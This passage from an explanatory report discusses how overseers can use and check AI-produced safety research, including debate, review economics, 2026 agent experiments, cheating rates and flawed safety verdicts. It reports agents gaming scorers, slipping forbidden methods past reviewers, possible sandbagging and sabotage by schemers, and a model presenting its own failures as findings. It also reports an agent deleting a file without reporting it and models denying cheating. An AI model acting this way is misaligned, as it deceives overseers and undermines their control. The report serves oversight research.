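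The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

People can benefit from debate as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. The participants chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted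 by confidence, raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Even the best result left about a third of the answers wrong, which would be far too many for judging whether a dangerous model is safe.

In the same study, debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper models might therefore lose some of the benefit of debate.

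None of these experiments used a real schemer. Kenton and colleagues came closest by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers, but it soon learned during training to ignore the instruction because right answers earned more reward. A schemer could have a stronger reason to give wrong answers despite the lower reward. The two debaters might also cooperate. MIRI warns that an AI checking another's design could let a flaw through in exchange for a share of the gains. Overseers can make this less likely by using a critic from a different developer and rewarding it for every real flaw it finds. They can also plant flaws and count how many the critic reports, although a schemer's flaws may be harder to find than the planted ones.

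### How good checking has to be

Suppose a company receives 1,000 pieces of work from an AI, and 50 of them are spoiled. Its reviewers wrongly reject 10 percent of the 950 good pieces and catch 80 percent of the bad ones. The company banks 855 good pieces and 10 bad ones. If each good piece is worth one unit and each bad piece does *H* units of harm, its net gain is:

855 − 10 × *H*

The company loses overall if the harm from one bad piece exceeds the benefit from about 85 good ones. If its reviewers catch only 20 percent of the bad pieces, 40 get through, and the break-even point falls to about 21 good pieces.

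The company could also review more strictly and accept that it will throw away more good work:

| Share of bad work caught | Share of good work rejected | Good pieces banked | Bad pieces banked | Break-even harm of one bad piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 855 | 10 | about 85 |
| 20% | 10% | 855 | 40 | about 21 |
| 98% | 50% | 475 | 1 | 475 |

If a bad piece of work does 60 units of harm, the company gains 255 units with the review that catches 80 percent of bad work and 415 with the strictest review, even though the strictest review rejects half of the good work. Strict review is wasteful when a hidden flaw would do little harm, so sending back whatever the reviewers can't follow makes most sense for the most sensitive work.

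A schemer would choose deliberately which pieces of work to spoil. If it spoiled 50, even reviewers who catch only 20 percent of bad work would almost certainly catch at least one, since the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 70,000. If they could recognise it as sabotage, they could expose the AI. But a schemer that spoiled just one piece would have an 80 percent chance of going undetected, and it would pick a piece where one flaw was enough for its purposes. The company can't rely on the average harm of past mistakes to estimate how much harm that flaw might do.

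A company that reviews each piece of an AI's work separately might also miss harm that the pieces cause only in combination. For example, two harmless-looking patches could together create a backdoor.

### What overseers can bank from a schemer

Overseers can safely use an AI's answer when they can check it completely and with little effort. Such answers include factorisations, machine-checked proofs of statements that people wrote and understood themselves, and many discoveries of security flaws. An engineer can confirm a flaw by using it to break into a test system. An assurance that no flaws remain is harder to check, because a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the software is secure.

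When an AI finds a flaw in software and writes a fix, the fix can be harder to trust than the finding. Engineers can rely on a short patch to an ordinary program if they read it and run tests that the AI can't alter. On the servers that hold the AI itself, a single backdoor might do more harm than all the other patches that year prevent. For those servers, the company could use the AI only to find flaws and have people or an older model write the fixes.

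Overseers can rely on a misaligned AI's experimental results if other researchers can repeat the experiment with their own code and data and choose what to measure. Checking that the conclusions in the AI's report follow from its figures isn't enough, because the AI may have invented the figures. Even if repeating an experiment takes as many resources as running it the first time, the AI has saved people the effort of thinking of it. But they can rely only on what the experiment directly showed. If a tool caught 95 percent of the deceptive models in a test, that doesn't show it would catch the misaligned AI itself.

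Overseers mostly can't rely on conceptual research from a schemer. They can still treat its arguments as suggestions and look for ways to test them, but the AI would then influence which ideas they work on. Once the company in the running example discovers its model's hidden goal, it could keep the two methods for catching deceptive models after repeating the experiments, but it would have to set aside any argument from the model that its successor would be safe.

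## How good AI-produced safety research has been when tested

In 2026, several research teams gave AI agents whole safety problems, let them work for days and then scored the results. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how much humans gain (*h*), at least from research that a test can score.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. People may one day have to train AIs that know more than they do. As a stand-in for that problem, the agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weak one, which were often wrong. Ideally, the strong model would end up as good as if it had learned from correct answers. Wen and colleagues measured how close it came:

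gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent using the weak model's answers, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

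The methods did less well on other tasks and models. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences. Even so, the methods had nearly solved a small version of the problem without clearly improving a commercial model.

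The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. On the programming problems, they were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgements of which programs worked, but they ran the programs instead. Blocking one trick led them to find others. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on entirely new data, as they had done with mathematics and programming.

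The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, which fits Christiano's claim that checking research is much easier than producing it. But they expect that if developers reward only high scores, agents will produce methods that are hard to check.

People also chose the agents' starting research directions. Nine agents that were each given a different direction improved faster and scored higher than nine that chose their own and soon converged on a few approaches. Clark (2026) describes proposing directions as humans' only meaningful role in the research, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 454*.

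### Ten alignment failures

The largest test so far came in August 2026, when Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The agents made progress on all ten, though much more on some than on others:

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
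| Deception | Said things it knew to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in the material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helped with harmful requests that had been disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group determine what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information when it shouldn't have | 57% |
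| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The gap is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that goes from being honest in 40 percent of cases to 70 percent has closed half of it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, its combined score is 40 percent, while the ordinary average is 57. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

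Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose one of its own and write a short paper describing it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and checked that the method broke no rules, such as the ban on copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agent had to write the paper before seeing the score, so it couldn't invent an explanation to fit the result.

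To check that the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark for each failure from the agents. Training with the top method improved the model's results on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement didn't carry over.

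These results are easy to bank, because other researchers can take the published code and benchmarks and repeat the training themselves.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because public benchmarks already existed for them. They also thought such work was comparatively safe to automate because its results could be scored. Their results therefore may not apply to work that is harder to score, such as scalable oversight or finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

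The choice also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, including some too minor in weak models to justify a benchmark but potentially dangerous in stronger ones. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The hidden goal in the running example would probably be left out, because the model behaves well in every situation the company can score and the agents would have nothing to improve.

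### Agents and human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception it did 20 percent better, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

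The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. For three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas improved the model's behaviour without harming its other abilities. That may mostly show how hard it is to get a training method right without trying it.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods all closed 50 percent of the gap, and random variation typically moved a measured score by 5 points either way, the best would appear to close about 63 percent. The hidden benchmarks and Petri audits show that the improvements are real, but the exact margin over the humans doesn't mean much. Anthropic treats the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

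The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The agents' figure doesn't include the cost of the computers that trained the small models.

The agents mostly used already published methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals followed one known approach, in which the small model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting from a researcher's idea didn't improve the agents' results, whereas assigned directions had helped in Wen and colleagues' April experiment. Those directions were loose, while these agents had to begin with one specific proposal and had all read the same survey of earlier work.

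This is good evidence that AI can supply a great deal of ordinary research labour, but weaker evidence on whether it can supply ideas that human researchers lack.

### Cheating and sandbagging in the August experiment

A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods that the agents tried for cheating, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, or described a forbidden method in a way meant to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

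The true number could be higher, because another copy of Opus 4.8 decided which suspicious cases counted as cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection". None of the experiments in this section tested an AI known to be scheming.

A scheming AI would have found it hard to pass off a useless method as a good one, because the hidden benchmark would probably have exposed it. It could more easily have deliberately underperformed. The agents closed 26 percent of the gap on sycophancy and still beat every human idea, but their scores would have been the same if they could have closed 60 percent and chose not to. Chen and colleagues could have looked for this by running a different developer's model on the same problem, but both models might fall short because they were unable to do better.

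In a smaller experiment, they had a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, help align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on, so it is weaker evidence than a score from a hidden test.

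The winning set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. A person spending a minute on each could read them all in 40 hours, so this work is unusually easy to inspect. But the experiment also let one model influence the character of a stronger one. If Sonnet 5 had been a schemer, the experiment could have increased the AI's gains (*a*) as well as the humans', and an audit for ten known failures might not have revealed it.

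### Choosing experiments and judging results

The agents in both Anthropic experiments could easily try many methods and see a score each time, but researchers often have to choose just a few experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the skill of choosing experiments separately from programming. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words, a second AI writes and runs the code, and the first AI decides what to try next. The first AI has 40 hours of computing on a single chip for its experiments. The second AI is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the first AI gains no advantage from being better at programming.

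Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the same eight tasks as the AIs under the same conditions, and compared each AI with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a given result, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

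The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months. So recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching results of a given quality. At least one of the tasks involves making models resist adversarial prompts, but most concern AI development in general, so the same skill could speed up work on more powerful AI.

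The tasks are deliberately easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of both models they tried fell by roughly half, although with only four tasks the drop could have been due to chance. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments. They found combinations and modifications of known techniques, but no technique with a structurally new part. The human experts didn't produce one either, so 40 hours may be too short to develop one.

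The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognising when an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Overseers who receive research from such a model should therefore repeat the important experiments, even if they trust its motives.

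Models have done worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better, and kept 92 pairs on which they had strong opinions. The paper estimates that a human researcher would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and random guessing on 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time. The researchers themselves could be wrong about which project would succeed. A forum post about *TASTE* also cautions that good judgement on problems people can check may not carry over to problems they can't.

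Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

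Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own research.

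Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work is finished. A draft can still save time, but how much depends on how long its mistakes take to find and fix. The mistake in the pilot experiment would be quick to fix once noticed, but anyone who read only the model's conclusions might have believed them. The models did become good enough at one basic charting task that Epoch removed it from the test and partly automated it.

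### How often agents cheat

Carelessness and weak judgement reduce what people gain from AI research, and dishonesty reduces it further. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

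The rates differ enormously between models. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
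| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Developers can evidently make cheating rare on tasks like these, but the rates may not apply to other kinds of task. Models cheated much more in cybersecurity tests that summer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

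*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Strict instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent, but some models cheated more when told not to.

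Earlier figures had looked better, partly because developers didn't always check for cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported pass rates near 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench but, according to Kouremetis, included no audit for cheating.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such a model could be more dangerous when the stakes are higher. An Anthropic study from August, described by InternetUA, gives this concern some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misalignment.

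A low rate of cheating is reassuring about an approval-seeker, but it is much weaker evidence that a model isn't a schemer. A patient schemer wouldn't risk its good record to finish a routine task, so it might cheat less often than an honest but careless model.

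## How sound results can add up to a wrong safety verdict

Before a company deploys a new model, somebody has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that it is safe. That decision can be wrong even if every experiment is sound. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how this can happen when AI agents have produced much of the evidence. The paper assumes that these agents are not scheming.

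### A chain of safety verdicts

Bowkis and colleagues call the final judgement an overall safety assessment. It is a single probability, based on all the evidence, that the next model is not scheming. It can take the form of a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. The assessment has to be calibrated, so if a developer gives each of 100 models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming. It also has to show a low enough risk to justify deployment.

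The plan begins with a model, Agent 0, that really isn't scheming. Agent 0 helps people study Agent 1. If the assessment of Agent 1 is good enough, Agent 1 joins the research workforce and helps people study Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The developer hopes each model will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the earlier model can do the research needed to align it. Each assessment also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the new model's research well enough to assess its successor.

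People do less of the work as the chain goes on. At first they choose research directions and interpret the results. Later, agents invent the methods and measures and draft the assessments, while people act more like a research funder. Transformer compares the process to the telephone game, in which "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked".

This plan could fail because Agent 0 was a schemer and sabotaged the research. It could also fail because nobody found a way to align some later model, although the developer would then know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider a developer that fails but is confident it has succeeded. They don't count isolated cheating as scheming, so their argument covers approval-seeking and careless AIs as well as honest ones.

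### Judgements that people tend to get wrong

Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call tasks with such clear standards of success crisp, and tasks without them fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't explain exactly how. The paper is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A developer could reduce random mistakes by adding reviewers, but if reviewers all tend to make the same mistake, adding more only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

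One such task is judging how much an experiment shows about the more dangerous model a developer wants to deploy. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, signals inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave. It is also hard to judge which research is worth doing and how to combine many results into one probability.

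Even the experiments that Carlsmith counts as normal science require fuzzy judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent a scenario, interpret the model's response and decide what to report. A reviewer who checks only the code and the statistics could miss a mistake in any of these steps.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find

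Human researchers also misjudge evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to catch. The first is that training removes the errors human judges notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of papers, and reviewers can recognise 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80, the papers are much better, but the reviewers now find no errors and may conclude that none are left.

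Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours about a similar effect in the board game Go. A program that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, but loses badly to a strong player. Human reviewers don't improve much from one model to the next, so an AI could likewise learn tricks that satisfy them.

AIs may also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. Agents with the same network and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. They can produce so many papers that nobody can trace how the results depend on one another, and reviewers struggling to keep up will miss more mistakes. Finally, a method for aligning a superintelligence may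 rely on ideas that people can't follow, however carefully they read.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how large it is. The paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. It does note that current models behave worse on harder tasks. GPT-5.5, for instance, falsely reported success in 29 percent of its attempts at impossible programming tasks. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

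The August experiment on ten alignment failures shows how similar the work of AI researchers can be. On power seeking, 95 percent of the methods Chen and colleagues collected used the same general approach of training a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Claude models also reviewed the code and judged the audits, so a shared blind spot could have affected several checks at once, but some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules, which the blind spot wouldn't have affected.

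### Ten papers and one assumption

A safety verdict can be badly wrong even if none of the papers behind it contains a mistake. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers about Agent N+1, and each correctly reports a good result. A good result has a probability of 0.8 if Agent N+1 is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, so each paper favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. Before reading them, the company thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming after reading all ten are:

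(0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰ = 1 to 1,024

The chance of scheming is then about 0.1 percent, and the company would probably feel safe deploying the model.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption. The example in Bowkis and colleagues' paper is the persona selection model, a theory on which training gets an AI to play one of the many characters it has learned about from human writing. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false for Agent N+1, and that in this case good results appear with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The probability that a schemer produces ten good results is:

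0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

A safe model produces ten good results with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. It is only about ten times as likely to do so as a scheming model, so the chance of scheming is about 9 percent. By treating the papers as independent, the company underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 90.

More papers of the same kind hardly help:

| Papers with good results | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | If a shared assumption has a 10% chance of failing | If a shared assumption has a 1% chance of failing |
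|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | almost zero | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The company would do much better to test the assumption. If it could reduce the assumption's chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent, ten papers would leave about a 1 percent chance of scheming. It could also vary its evidence so that five papers relied on one assumption and five on another. If each assumption had a separate 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of scheming would be about 1.6 percent.

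The company may not know which assumptions its papers share. The papers may have common weaknesses because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or the whole field thinks about the problem in the same way. A shared assumption can also suddenly become false. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time. The company could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

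Analysts made this mistake when pricing bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis, according to a commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. They estimated how often loans would fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Their models fitted that data well, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong when prices fell.

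### Whether researchers would discover the mistake

Other sciences rely on fuzzy judgements and still make progress. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Correction can be slow, as with a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that, according to Transformer, contained clear evidence of fraud but helped steer research for nearly 20 years. Even so, scientists could discover the problem and try something else.

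Charlie Griffin suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack tasks on which researchers can safely learn from real outcomes. An overoptimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Researchers who want to make a model better at programming, by contrast, can run its programs and see whether they work.

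Irving thinks researchers get more than one attempt, since they can learn from current models, but he also thinks models may behave differently once they surpass human ability. He gives a small example from his work on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Anybody could recognise this failure, so the team could correct it. A more capable model might fail in a way that people didn't recognise, or that gave them no time to respond.

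### Replies

Overseers might avoid being misled by treating AI research with suspicion. Another commenter on the LessWrong summary expects them to know that some of the research is bad but not which parts, and so to give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change overseers' minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, AI research would mostly be less useful than its volume suggests, and false confidence would be a smaller problem.

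Discounting each paper, as careful people plausibly would, doesn't solve the problem if there are enough papers. Suppose the company in the example treats each good result as favouring safety by only 1.1 to 1. After ten papers, it would put the chance of scheming at 28 percent, which is too pessimistic. After 100 papers, it would put the chance below 0.01 percent, although the real figure is still about 9 percent because the papers share an assumption. The company would need to limit the combined effect of all papers that rely on the same assumption, however many there are.

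Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects human researchers to understand what an AI of roughly their own ability is doing, because alignment is their field. They could also ask models to repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition is a good way to expose flukes and careless mistakes, but it won't expose a false assumption that every repetition depends on. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that human science is reliable because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A developer could imitate this by using models from several companies, though those models may have learned from much of the same data.

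Much safety work doesn't need an overall verdict. For example, a method that makes a model harder to jailbreak is useful even if nobody can say how likely the model is to scheme. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as one reason for working on failures that a benchmark can score.

Measurement might also replace some of the vague judgements behind the verdict with figures that people can check. An engineer who tests AI in physical systems, replying to the LessWrong summary, proposes listing the situations that matter, measuring how many of them the tests have covered, and continually searching for kinds of situation that the list leaves out. The engineer accepts that this doesn't help with combining related evidence, and that it works least well when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it, as a schemer would.

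### Possible remedies

As in the earlier physics example, researchers could rely on skills carrying over from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned the wrong thing. People also couldn't confirm that the skill had carried over without a better way to judge the new test or a theory that reliably predicts how AI training generalises.

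Scalable oversight could break the assessment into smaller questions. Some would still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, but that is acceptable as long as they are easier to answer than the original question. Combining the answers is more difficult. Methods like debate usually treat an argument as a series of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies already map such dependencies in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, but they can only include the dependencies they know about. Leike reports that his team focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much progress.

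Another proposal is to condense the research. An agent would periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies meant to convey the same lessons. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent, reading only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the originals. People would have much less to read and could examine each study more closely. But if 1,000 papers shared a false assumption, an accurate condensation would probably contain it too. People would be more likely to notice the assumption in five studies than in 1,000, although the scoring wouldn't reward the agent for pointing it out.

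Developers can also ask for more varied research. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could test a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. On power seeking, the most successful method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 out of 100, and the trained model did much better in audits. On sycophancy, novelty also rose, but the model did worse in audits. Varied methods aren't always better, but they make it less likely that all of a developer's evidence will fail together.

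Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau helped found in 2026, plans to combine theory with experiments. A false result would then be accepted only if two different kinds of check both missed it, much as with the two groups of five papers in the example. Resolution expects its proofs to describe only simplified versions of real AI systems, so they will still need experimental support. Its founders are "not confident" that automated research will succeed in time, even without scheming.

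Researchers can test some of these remedies now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that people know the right answers but the agents don't. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with AI help.

### When more research leaves people weaker

Patches, proofs and monitoring tools can still help people if the overall assessment is wrong. Research that mainly supports the assessment affects people's safety through the decisions they make after reading it.

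Suppose a scheming Agent N+1 would have a 20 percent chance of taking lasting control if the company gave it broad access, and a 1 percent chance under tight restrictions. After reading ten papers and treating them as independent, the company estimates the risk of broad access at about 0.02 percent (0.1 percent × 20 percent) and grants it. Because the papers share an assumption, the real risk is about 1.8 percent (9 percent × 20 percent). Tight restrictions would have kept it to about 0.09 percent. The research was accurate, but it still led the company to take 20 times the risk it would have taken under tight restrictions.

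This mistake increases the AI's gains (*a* in the earlier account of gains and losses) even though no AI planned it. Agent N did honest work and may get nothing for it, while Agent N+1 receives the access. The company could avoid the mistake by keeping the restrictions regardless of the assessment, but then the papers would have no effect on how much it trusts its models, and it would have to give up any work that needs broader access.

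## Whether people gain understanding or only finished products

Overseers can check an AI's work and use it for years without knowing why it works. The company in the running example kept two methods for catching deceptive models after repeating the experiments behind them. Its engineers might be able to explain both methods, or they might just have two programs that passed every test. Whether they could explain the methods would matter little while the AI cooperated, but a great deal if it became hostile and the programs stopped working.

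### What understanding lets people do

The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Many mathematicians disliked the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that their dislike had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

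Philosophers often define understanding by what it allows a person to do. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that someone who understands an explanation should be able to put it in their own words and reason the same way about similar cases. An overseer who understands an AI's result in this sense can explain why it holds, predict when it will fail and extend it to a new case without the AI's help.

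### Why understanding affects power

Suppose the company's AI invents a method that catches deceptive models by reading a signal inside the network. If the engineers know what the signal is and why deception produces it, they can look for the same signal in a model with a different design. They can also work out how a model might hide the signal, and then check whether the AI is hiding it. If they know only that the method caught 95 percent of deceptive models in a test, they may have to ask the AI to adapt it to each new model, and a scheming AI could weaken the method each time.

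Suppose the method lowers the AI's chance of winning a conflict (*p*) by 0.4 percentage points, but each new model makes it useless until somebody adapts it. Engineers who understand the method can adapt it themselves and keep that reduction indefinitely. Without that understanding, they will lose the reduction when the next model arrives, unless they give the AI a permanent role in its own supervision, which would increase the AI's gains (*a*).

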